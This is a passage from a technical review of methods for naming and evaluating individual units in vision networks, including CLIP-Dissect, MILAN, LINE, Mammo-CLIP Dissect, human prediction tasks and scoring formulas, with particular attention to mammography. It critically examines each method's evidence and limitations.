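Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for a known class. They used ImageNet photographs as probe images and the 1,000 class names as the concept set. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name for 95% of the units, but for only 16% when they replaced its score with cosine similarity. In a scene network, they compared CLIP-Dissect with network dissection on the 267 classes that also have a Broden label. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of these correctly and network dissection 44%, although only network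 dissection used Broden's labels.

CLIP-Dissect can name a concept that never appears in the probe images. With a collection that contained no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP gave these slightly higher scores for "heron" than the other pictures. Network dissection cannot name an absent concept, because the IoU with that concept is always zero. Suitable probe images still help, since accuracy over all 1,000 classes was 46% with this collection, less than half the figure for ImageNet photographs.

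Hidden units have no known correct names, so Oikarinen and Weng asked people to compare the proposed names with top-activating images. Two evaluators rated 500 random units from two networks, giving 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor one. The average score was 0.655. In a larger study, online workers gave the names an average of 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave randomly chosen names an average of 2.61, so part of the 3.57 reflects lenient rating.

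Oikarinen and Weng also used the score to estimate how many units are interpretable. They chose a cutoff of 0.16 because names scoring above it had an average rating of 0.75, and found that 70% of the scene network's units and 78% of the object network's units passed. This test is a form of concept match, measured per image and only on the strongest responses. When they looked at images from the top 1% or 5% of a unit's responses instead of the top 0.1%, many were only loosely related to the unit's name.

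A method that scores whole images can name units for concepts without an outline, such as breast density, but it ignores where in the image a unit fires. In the early layers of a network for photographs, it gave the name "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue, and it missed that another unit responds to white backgrounds. In a network for mammograms, it could name a unit "implant" when the unit responds to a label that technicians often place on images of implants.

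### Descriptions written from scratch

Even a list of 20,000 words has no entry for "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". MILAN produced this description for one unit, because it writes its own text instead of choosing from a list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built it from two trained models. For a unit's 15 top-activating images, with the firing regions marked, a captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the regions $E$ with the words $d$. A language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use these words for any unit. MILAN generates up to 50 candidate descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

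$$
\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)
$$

As in CLIP-Dissect, the second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost any unit.

To train these models, the team collected 60,000 descriptions from online workers, three for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. They tested MILAN on networks left out of the training data and compared its descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored 0.31–0.38, and network dissection scored 0.21–0.25. MILAN did worse with unfamiliar subjects. For example, it described a unit whose images included brass instruments as "noodle dishes".

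Hernandez and colleagues warn that MILAN's captioning model may behave unexpectedly far outside its training domain, and *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for unit descriptions, also lists MILAN's dependence on its own dataset as a limitation. Adapting MILAN to mammograms would probably require radiologists to describe thousands of units, the work that automatic naming is supposed to save.

MILAN's descriptions helped to find units that were causing some of a network's mistakes. Hernandez and colleagues trained a network on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on photographs with random and usually wrong names. Of the 1,024 units they examined, MILAN described 300 with words such as "text" or "letter". Switching off 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8%. When the team applied the same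 procedure to all units, regardless of their descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point.

Describe-and-Dissect, introduced by Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, combines existing models instead of training new ones. It first takes the probe images that activate the unit most strongly, crops them to the regions where the unit fires, and adds the crops to the probe set. A captioning model describes the images and crops that activate the unit most strongly, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes ten pictures of each candidate. The method selects a candidate based on how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how closely they resemble the unit's original top images.

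The generated pictures help separate what a unit detects from what merely appears alongside it. If every top image shows a shark in blue water, pictures of blue water without sharks can show whether the unit responds to the shark or the water.

In Bai and colleagues' own study, online workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best more than twice as often as that of the strongest competing method. Describe-and-Dissect did less well in a broader test by Oikarinen and colleagues. They had workers mark which images contained the named concept, including images that activated the unit only weakly, and correlated the answers with the unit's responses. Averaged over two networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Describe-and-Dissect. The two methods scored about the same on a ResNet-50, so most of the difference came from the other network,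 a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches.

Linear Explanations did best in this test, at 0.19, although it gave each unit only one concept from a fixed list, choosing the one that best fit the unit's whole range of responses. Oikarinen and colleagues think that descriptions from language models are often too specific because they are based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly, and that their quality varies more from unit to unit. They add that online workers may favour simple descriptions, so specialised domains may need expert raters.

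*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names units by repeatedly proposing concepts and testing them. For each unit, it starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model reads the names and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the concept's score is the unit's average response to them. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the top three, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's name. One unit was first labelled "pool table", but the search found that it responded more strongly to "weightlifting". The team reports that about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

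*CoSy* tests names on generated pictures of the concept. Across six networks, LINE's average AUC on this benchmark was between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 for CLIP-Dissect. But LINE chooses names by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit, so a test that also uses generated pictures favours it. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well each unit's responses to a set of images correlated with an image-text model's scores for how well the name fitted each image. All the average correlations were below 0.1. LINE had the highest on four networks, but Describe-and-Dissect did better on the two scene networks.

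For a mammogram network, both methods would need a generator that can produce convincing examples of each finding. If its pictures of "amorphous calcification" looked wrong, a unit that detects real amorphous calcifications might not respond to them, and the method would not choose the correct name. LINE would also need to start from a list other than ImageNet's classes.

### CLIP-Dissect for mammograms

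In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP-Dissect to mammograms. They replaced CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, the model for mammograms and reports that Nakka had studied with a sparse autoencoder, and replaced the list of common English words with 763 concepts compiled with two radiologists. Of these, 369 are mammographic terms for anatomy, locations, findings, interpretations and follow-up, drawn from BI-RADS, image annotations, reports and the radiologists' suggestions. The other 394 are everyday words for materials, nature, objects and colours.

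Salahuddin and colleagues mainly compared two networks of the same design. One was trained only on ImageNet, and the other, Mammo-CLIP's image encoder, was also trained on mammograms and their reports. The probe images came from VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of mammograms. For each of three layers, they calculated each network's average score over all units and concepts and used the higher average as the cutoff. They counted a concept as learned if its score reached that cutoff.

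By this measure, the mammography network had learned more concepts of both kinds, and most of them were mammographic. Findings and interpretations were consistently among its top three categories. The last layer of the general network matched words such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

This comparison can't show that training on mammograms produces more units for mammographic concepts, though that is plausible, because the labelling model changed along with the network. Salahuddin and colleagues labelled each network's units with an image-text model that used that network as its image encoder. For the general network, the image encoder was trained on ImageNet and the text encoder on biomedical text, and they describe no joint training of the two. CLIP's similarities are meaningful because its encoders were trained together on matching image-text pairs. Without such training, the similarity between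 a mammogram and the word "calcification" may be close to arbitrary. Units in the general network could then receive names like "goblet" even if some of them were excellent calcification detectors.

Using Mammo-CLIP to label its own units can hide the network's mistakes. If its image encoder confuses harmless calcified blood vessels with suspicious calcifications, the unit and its label may share that mistake, and the label will still score well.

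The cutoff also makes the counts hard to interpret. At least one score in any set is as high as the average, so the network with the higher average will always appear to have learned something, even if its weights are random. A shared cutoff assumes that both labelling models score on the same scale. Suppose one gives scores from −5 to −1 and the other from −1 to 1, with an average of 0. The cutoff is then 0, and every concept in the first network falls below it, however well the labelling model ranks them.

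Some of the matches are probably accidental. The mammography network had learned 298 of the 763 concepts by this measure. The published counts imply that these included 240 of the 369 mammographic terms (65%) and 58 of the 394 everyday words (15%). Few words for materials, objects or colours describe anything in a mammogram, so the 15% match rate suggests that a concept can meet the measure fairly easily without a real match.

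Further runs in the study's appendix show that the result depends heavily on the labelling model and images. When ordinary CLIP labelled both networks using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the result reversed, and the general network's units matched more concepts of both kinds, including mammographic ones. Most of its mammographic matches must be accidental because ImageNet photographs show everyday subjects, although a shape term such as "rod-like" could fit some of them.

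In another pair of runs, each network again had its own labelling model, and the probe images mixed mammograms with photographs. The mammography network did better, and no concept passed the cutoff for the general network. None of the runs used Mammo-CLIP to label both networks on mammograms, which would be the fairest test of the main claim.

### The implant and calcification units

The study's examples of single units don't depend on the comparison between networks. Salahuddin and colleagues tested unit 451 in the mammography network's last layer on 84 mammograms, half of them with breast implants. Four of its five best-matching concepts mentioned implants, and so did four of its five top-activating images show them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a unit ranked the 84 images at random, the probability that at least four of the top five would show implants is

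$$
\frac{\binom{42}{4}\binom{42}{1} + \binom{42}{5}}{\binom{84}{5}} \approx 0.18
$$

A layer of 1,000 such units would contain about 180 that did at least as well. The name is also uncertain, because the team set the number of top images to 84, which included every image. If the team used the same weights as CLIP-Dissect, the image that activated the unit least would count almost as much as the one that activated it most. A much better test would compare the unit's responses to the 42 images with implants and the 42 without, which are already labelled.

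The team tested unit 242 on the VinDr-Mammo test set, which has about 4,000 images. Its top five images all showed several calcifications, and its five best-matching concepts all contained the word "calcification". This result is more convincing than one from a set chosen so that half the images contain calcifications, but how much more depends on how common calcifications are in VinDr-Mammo.

A radiologist confirmed that the top images showed three of the five named types (benign, benign skin and cluster calcifications), but not secretory calcifications. The fifth name, "stable calcification", can't be judged from a single mammogram, because it means the calcification hasn't changed since an earlier one. Similarly, one of the implant unit's names was "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the labelling relies on a keyword, such as "calcification",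 and largely ignores the rest of the phrase. The evidence therefore supports a unit for calcifications in general, but not for any particular type.

### Concepts gained and lost in fine-tuning

Salahuddin and colleagues also fine-tuned the mammography network separately for four tasks: classifying breast density, assigning a BI-RADS cancer category, detecting masses and detecting suspicious calcifications. They used the original Mammo-CLIP to name the network's units before and after fine-tuning, so any change in the names can't be due to a different labelling model.

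Fine-tuning for masses hardly changed the number of mass-related concepts, and fine-tuning for density slightly reduced the number of density-related ones. Fine-tuning for suspicious calcifications increased the number of calcification concepts in the middle and last layers. In the last layer, the lists differed as follows:

| Only before fine-tuning | Only after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| suture calcification | calcifications in a mass |
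| amorphous calcification | dystrophic calcification |
| rod-like | skin calcification |
| | diffusely scattered punctate calcification |
| | secretory calcification |
| | rim-like calcification |
| | eggshell calcification |

Amorphous calcifications can be a sign of cancer, but most of the new types are benign, which is surprising for a network trained to detect suspicious calcifications. The radiologists suggested that benign calcifications are sometimes larger and denser, which makes them easier to see. A network also needs to recognise benign calcifications to rule them out.

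Salahuddin and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that the labelling responded mainly to the word "calcification". If several calcification terms have almost the same score for a unit, a small change in its responses could change which term becomes its label. The increase in calcification concepts is therefore better supported than the change from one type to another. Repeating the fine-tuning from different random starting points would show how much of the list changes by chance.

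Salahuddin and colleagues also examined the concepts that never passed the cutoff, of which 54 remained after they removed terms that overlapped with learned ones. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, such as "radial folds", so it is reassuring that the mammography network did not match them. Another six concerned architectural distortion. They suggest that this finding is subtle and may have been rare in the training data. However, the experts in the 2018 mammogram study recognised it in the top-activating patches of some units. The network here may lack such units, or Mammo-CLIP may be unable to match the phrase with the right images.

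### What the labelling model has to recognise

An open vocabulary makes it easy to add a missing word such as "calcification", but the word doesn't help if the labelling model can't tell which images it fits. In the four-mammogram example, suppose CLIP gave all four images the same three similarities. Each concept would then fit both units' top images equally well, so every score would be zero. Unit A would still respond to calcifications, but its name would depend on tiny, meaningless differences. This failure is harder to notice than a missing word because the right word is on the list and the unit still gets a name.

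Oikarinen and Weng acknowledged that their method works well only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well. They expected it to struggle with networks for highly specialised tasks, such as classifying astronomical images, and suggested replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the domain. Mammo-CLIP is such a model. It linked the calcification unit to a medical finding but could not reliably name the type.

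Mammo-CLIP's training text may be part of the difficulty. VinDr-Mammo has no radiology reports, so Mammo-CLIP's developers used templates to generate some from its annotations. The model can't learn the difference between secretory and dystrophic calcifications from these reports unless the annotations record it.

Good performance at classification doesn't guarantee good labelling. After the team fine-tuned Mammo-CLIP's image encoder, the encoder reached an AUC of 0.975 for suspicious calcifications and 0.874 for masses. But the labelling used the encoder before fine-tuning, and it required matching images to 763 words and phrases rather than answering one yes-or-no question. Nakka's results for Mammo-CLIP before fine-tuning are also a reason for caution, as is Bouzid and colleagues' decision not to show X-rays to GPT-4o, a general model.

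Researchers could check a medical labelling model on output units whose meaning is already known, as Oikarinen and Weng did with CLIP. A chest X-ray classifier has one output for each finding, so they could count how often the labelling model gives the right name when shown the images that activate each output most strongly. The classifier would have to be accurate, because even a good labelling model would look poor if an output often fired on the wrong X-rays. For types of calcification, they would also need mammograms in which radiologists had recorded the type.

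## Testing whether people can predict a unit without naming a concept

A labelling model can fail to recognise a concept even when the right word is on its list. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing people images that activate a unit and testing whether they can predict which new images will also activate it. This measures how predictable the unit is rather than how well it matches a concept, so nobody has to name one.

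### The two-image task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used such a test on units inside an image network. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly, and on the other side, nine that activate it very weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

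For a unit that responds to horizontal stripes, the strong references might show window blinds, a staircase and stacked planks, and the weak ones a fence, a radiator and a row of columns. The two new photographs show a slatted bench and a birch wood. The participant picks the bench by clicking a number from 1 to 3 below it, which also records their confidence, and the screen then shows the right answer. They could have noticed that the bench resembles the blinds, or ruled out the birch wood because it resembles the fence. Borowski and colleagues' network had a unit roughly like this, which distinguished horizontal from vertical stripes, and eight out of ten participants chose correctly for it.

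Participants can do this test without the word "stripes", and researchers don't need a list of concepts that includes it. The unit that responds to horizontal lines could get full credit here, even though network dissection labelled it "crosswalk", and so could units for calcifications or breast density. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, similarly argues that when a language model feature's score depends on a written description, it is hard to tell whether the description is poor or the feature is hard to interpret.

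The task also guards against hindsight because participants have to judge new images, which the experts who named mammogram units for Wu and colleagues did not have to do.

But a unit can pass this test without having a single meaning. If it responds to both cats and cars, the reference images that activate it strongly will probably show some of each, and a participant who sees a cat next to a pizza will choose the cat. The result also depends on the probe images, since people might learn to predict a calcification unit's responses to everyday photographs very well and still know nothing about how it responds to mammograms.

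### Natural images against synthetic ones

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how useful feature visualisations are. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image made by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase one unit's response. Supporters expect such images to isolate what the unit detects, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye usually shows the rest of the dog as well.

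The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. The first experiment tested ten people who knew convolutional networks on 45 units. Of these, 36 were chosen at random and nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants were right in 92% of trials with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they were close to chance. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Photographs worked better even for the nine hand-picked units.

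A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. Accuracy was 73% when people saw one strongly activating photograph and 91% when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. With synthetic images, it rose only from about 65% to 72%. An accuracy figure therefore depends on both the unit and the references people see beforehand.

Participants said they relied on colours, edges, repeated patterns, line direction and small objects. Units with clear object parts or shapes tended to be easy. The difficult ones often had very varied references, or a common feature that matched no familiar concept. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants got a trial right and couldn't say how they had done it. The test has the advantage of counting patterns that people can use but not describe, but this also means that high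 accuracy doesn't show what the unit detects.

The 92% is close to a best case, as Borowski and colleagues intended. They ranked 50,000 photographs by each unit's response, averaged over its activation map, and took the strongly activating test image from the top 110 and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20. The experiment did not test whether people could rank two images from between these extremes, where most images lie.

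### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

People may recognise the kind of image a unit responds to without knowing which part of it matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore made both test images from the same photograph. They covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy, placing it where it reduced the unit's response most in one and where the response stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

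The study recruited 323 people on Mechanical Turk, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts. The units came from nine layers of the same network. Each Mechanical Turk participant saw only one type of reference and answered 18 main trials.

| References | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| none | close to 50% | 60% |
| synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
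| photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends measuring an explanation's usefulness by how many percentage points it adds to people's accuracy. Photographs added about 40 points in the original task but only 6 or 7 in this one. Synthetic images did no better than photographs, even though they are supposed to be good at isolating the important part of an image. Combining the two, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch, didn't help much either. The references seem to help people recognise which images strongly activate a unit much more than they help them understand why.

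The 60% without references shows that people can often guess which square matters. If one square covers a dog's face and the other covers grass, the face is the likely answer for almost any unit. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) ran a version of the task with 191 participants. It changed how the second square was placed, because keeping the unit's response as high as possible often meant covering only background, which made the answer obvious.

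The 2021 study tests whether people can predict what makes a unit respond. It does not measure the unit's causal role, despite the word "causal" in its title.

### Larger and newer models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, used the original two-image task to compare nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet to newer designs such as vision transformers and including image encoders from CLIP. About 30 people answered for each of 767 units, giving more than 130,000 responses in total. Units in larger models were no more predictable than those in smaller ones, and units in newer models seemed less predictable than those in some older models.

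The team also looked for a way to identify predictable units from their activations alone. They expected units to be easier to predict if they had one sharp peak in the activation map rather than a more diffuse response, or if they responded to few images rather than many. Neither property was related to how well people predicted the units. The second result is a reason not to assume that sparse-autoencoder features are easy to understand just because few of them are active at once, although the study tested ordinary units.

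Comparing nine models cost at least $12,000 and covered only a small sample of their units. This led to the idea of replacing the participants.

### Replacing the person with a similarity measure

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the task with the Machine Interpretability Score. They assumed that people solve a trial by judging which test image looks more like the strong references and less like the weak ones. They replaced that judgement with DreamSim, an image-similarity measure tuned by its developers to agree with people's judgements of which pictures look alike. DreamSim uses several vision models to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compares two images by the cosine similarity of their lists.

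Let $E^+$ be the strong references and $E^-$ the weak ones, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test image $q$ and the images in a set $E$. The program first calculates how much more each test image resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

$$
\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)
$$

It then compares the test image that really activates the unit strongly, $q^+$, with the one that activates it weakly, $q^-$, and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

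$$
p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}
$$

The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different images. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the program's predictions are, and the team chose it so that the scores would cover about the same range as people's accuracy. The paper gives its value as 0.16, but the program presumably divides by this number rather than multiplying by it. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying could never give a probability above 0.66, and many units score above 0.9.

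Suppose $q^+$ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.35 to the weak ones, so that $\Delta(q^+)$ is 0.25. For $q^-$ the averages are 0.40 and 0.45, so $\Delta(q^-)$ is −0.05. The difference is 0.30, and

$$
p = \sigma(0.30/0.16) = \sigma(1.875) \approx 0.87
$$

If both test images resembled the two sets of references equally, $p$ would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

The score follows human results closely. Its correlation with people's average accuracy was 0.98 across the models in the 2023 study and 0.80 for individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for individual units, because people's accuracy is uncertain with only about 30 answers per unit.

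They also tested the score on units that nobody had yet examined. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on units chosen at random. This is stronger evidence than the first correlation because the researchers made their predictions before the participants answered.

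A similarity measure can rank networks correctly and still be a poor guide to which of their units people understand. When the team replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, an older measure, the correlation across models stayed at 0.98, but the correlation across units fell to about 0.5.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a related measure called clarity, which estimates how easily a person could see a common theme in a unit's example images. It also uses numerical representations of the images, and the team ran user studies to test how well it agrees with human perception.

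### More than 70 million units

Without human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 models, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. They estimate that testing this many with people would have cost more than a billion dollars. The average score per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The best units scored about equally well in most models, and the averages differed mainly because of the worst units. Some models had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5.

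Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. A single ResNet-50 showed the same pattern during training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, when it still classified poorly, and then declined as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a low score can be a side effect of learning something useful.

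The ResNet-50 scored above chance (0.5) even before training. Many of its units responded strongly to colour, so the reference images that strongly activated a given unit looked alike. A score above 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything.

Within models, scores were generally higher in wider layers and in deeper ones, though they dropped near the end. Wider layers have more units, so they may pack fewer concepts into each one, but another factor, such as depth, could also explain the higher scores in wider layers. Sparse autoencoders gave mixed results. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units averaged 0.91, their features scored about the same as the units. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.85, the features reached up to 0.92, with ten times as many features as units.

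Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to have high scores. They also warn that a network could score very well while the way it reaches decisions remains obscure, and that people might then trust it more than they should.

### From photographs to mammograms

No published study appears to have used the two-image task with medical images or with clinicians as observers, although there may be one in the medical literature. Claims about how well the task would work for a mammogram network therefore rest on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

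Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay participants, and concluded that future studies might not need experts. That conclusion may not apply to mammograms, because the experts in the study knew about neural networks, and the photographs showed dogs, food and other things that everyone has practice recognising. In mammograms, a radiologist may see at once that the strong references all contain a mass with spiculated edges, where a layperson sees 18 grey images with pale patches. If lay participants were right 55% of the time on such a unit and radiologists 90%, a study that used only lay participants would wrongly call it uninterpretable, as would a study that relied on a list of labels with no word for the finding.

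Laypeople may do as well as radiologists on some units. They can match clusters of white specks to those in the reference images, for example, without knowing what the specks are. Radiologists might even do worse on a unit that responds to a scanner's marker or the edge of the film, because they would be looking for disease. Testing both groups on the same units would show which units require medical knowledge to predict.

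A high accuracy could also be misleading, because mammograms differ in ways that are much easier to see than the findings. Suppose a unit responds to masses, and that 80% of its strongly activating mammograms happen to show dense breasts, compared with 20% of its weakly activating ones. A participant who ignores the masses and always picks the denser breast will be right whenever only the strongly activating image is dense, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials. In another 32% the two images are equally dense, and guessing gets half of these right. The participant's accuracy is

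$$
0.64 + \frac{0.32}{2} = 0.80
$$

without having noticed a single mass. Photographs have the same problem, but there the overall appearance of an image often does reflect what the unit detects. In a mammogram, the important part may be far too small to affect it.

Covering parts of one mammogram would remove this shortcut, because both copies show the same breast. The other shortcut would remain, because a participant who can see a mass will guess that covering it matters, whatever the unit responds to. A medical version of the test would need the condition without references, and radiologists would probably score above 60% in that condition.

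The studies rank images by averaging each activation map over the whole image, which could also hide small findings. A unit that responds strongly to one cluster of calcifications may have a lower average for that mammogram than for one where it responds weakly everywhere. Its strong references might then contain no calcifications, and even an expert would learn the wrong pattern.

Automation is tempting because radiologists' time is scarce. Collecting thirty answers for each of the 2,048 units in DeepMiner's last convolutional layer, at ten seconds per answer, would take about 170 hours. Collecting fewer would save time but let more units pass by luck. Someone who guesses has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, so about 110 of the units could reach 80% by chance.

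The Machine Interpretability Score would need only computing time, but it relies on DreamSim, which learned what looks alike from everyday subjects. To such a measure, most mammograms may look almost the same. If $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.91 to the strong references and 0.90 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has the reverse, then

$$
p = \sigma(0.02/0.16) \approx 0.53
$$

and the unit looks uninterpretable, even if a radiologist would get every trial right. The score uses no list of concepts, but the similarity measure still determines which patterns can count, much as Broden's labels do.

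Choosing a new value for $\alpha$ would spread such scores out, which would be enough if the small differences were in the right direction, but it wouldn't help if DreamSim ignored the specks and compared the shape of the breast. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest improving their score by fitting the similarity measure to more human judgements. For mammograms, those judgements would have to come from radiologists, who would compare images by their findings. Researchers would then have to check the new score against radiologists' accuracy on each unit, because LPIPS matched people almost perfectly across models but did much worse on individual units.

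## Whether the scores can be trusted

Network dissection scores the name given to a unit by intersection over union (IoU), experts in the mammogram study judged the image patches that activated each unit most, and the MAIRA-2 study used F1. Such scores are useful only if they fall when the name gets worse, and few studies have checked whether theirs do. Even a score that passes this check reflects only what makes a unit respond, and doesn't show whether the response affects the network's output.

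### Two tests for a formula

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a unit's name as a prediction that the unit will fire on images that show the named concept and on no others. Recall is then the share of firing images that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's images on which the unit fires. Researchers who treat the unit as a detector for the concept swap the two terms. For the unit that fires on two dogs and a cat, "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, but only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

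Two tests extend this example to any unit whose correct name is known. The missing labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which makes the concept too specific, as if "pet" had become "dog". The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random images, which makes the concept too general. The score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each formula to run from 0 to 1 and counted a unit as a success if its score fell by more than 0.001. A formula passed if more than 90% of units were successes in each test, both for real units from vision and language networks and for simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

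In their second experiment, the team used each formula to score every pairing of a unit with a name, then measured how well it ranked the right pairs above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0. The units were mostly output units, each of which stands for a known class.

Some of the formulas need a definition:

- AUC is the probability that an image on which the unit fires fits the concept better than one on which it doesn't.
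- Inverse AUC is the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than one without it.
- Mean activation difference is the unit's average response to images with the concept minus its average response to the rest.
- AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the cutoff for the concept changes.

The table gives results for ten of the 18 formulas. Each percentage is the share of real units whose score fell as it should.

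| Formula | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Ranking of known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.757 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.695 |
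| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |

Only the first five passed. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always put names in the same order and get the same ranking score. The ranking experiment separates good formulas from bad ones less sharply than the label tests do, since precision came close to F1. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that output units may differ from the hidden units researchers want to explain.

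Deleting labels at random is an artificial way to make a concept too specific, but the same five formulas passed when the team used real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, but its ranking score dropped close to zero when they added 1 to every response of the units in a bird classifier, even though the next layer of a network could easily cancel such a shift. Correlation subtracts each list's average before making the same calculation, so the shift doesn't affect it.

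### Why rare concepts mislead

Most of the failures have the same cause, which matters a lot in medicine. Suppose 100 of 100,000 chest X-rays show a rare disease, and a unit outputs 1 on those 100 and 0 on the rest. The table compares the correct name for the unit with one that covers only 50 of the 100 and one that covers all 100 plus 100 other X-rays.

| Formula | Right name | Too specific | Too general |
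|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

The overly general name is wrong for half the X-rays it covers, but its AUC is almost perfect. AUC compares the 100 X-rays that make the unit fire with the 99,900 others, and only 100 of the others carry a false label. If the disease appeared in 10% of X-rays, the same mistake would lower AUC to 0.94. Mean activation difference barely penalises the overly specific name, because the 50 X-rays that the name leaves out hardly raise the average response of the 99,950 unlabelled ones. IoU ignores X-rays that neither make the unit fire nor carry the label, so it reflects both errors however many such X-rays there are.

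A good formula can still give misleading scores if the sample contains too many images that make the unit fire. Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on samples in which half the images were those the unit responded to most strongly and the rest were random. Sampling this way is common in studies of language models. The share of units that passed the extra labels test fell from almost 100% to 60%.

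F1 has the same problem. Suppose a feature is active in one report in 1,000, and its description fits all of those reports as well as 1% of the others. In a sample where half the reports activate the feature, precision is 1/1.01, or 0.99, and F1 is about 0.995. Among all reports, precision is

$$
\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09
$$

and F1 is only 0.17. Bouzid and colleagues used samples that were half active where possible, and so did Renzulli and colleagues. Their scores are therefore better for comparing descriptions than for estimating how reliably a description would pick out a feature's images or reports in a hospital's archive.

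IoU's success in these tests doesn't justify every use of it either. For each formula, Oikarinen and colleagues chose the activation threshold that worked best on a small set of units, whereas network dissection always keeps the top 0.5% of values. Suppose the lungs fill 30% of each X-ray, and a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, all inside the lungs and split equally between the two. Its IoU with "lungs" is 0.005/0.3, or 0.0167. If the right lung makes up half the lung area, the IoU with "right lung" is 0.0025/0.1525, or 0.0164. The difference is too small to pass the missing labels test, so when a concept is much larger than the mask, IoU barely distinguishes the right name from one that is too specific.

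### What top-activating images leave out

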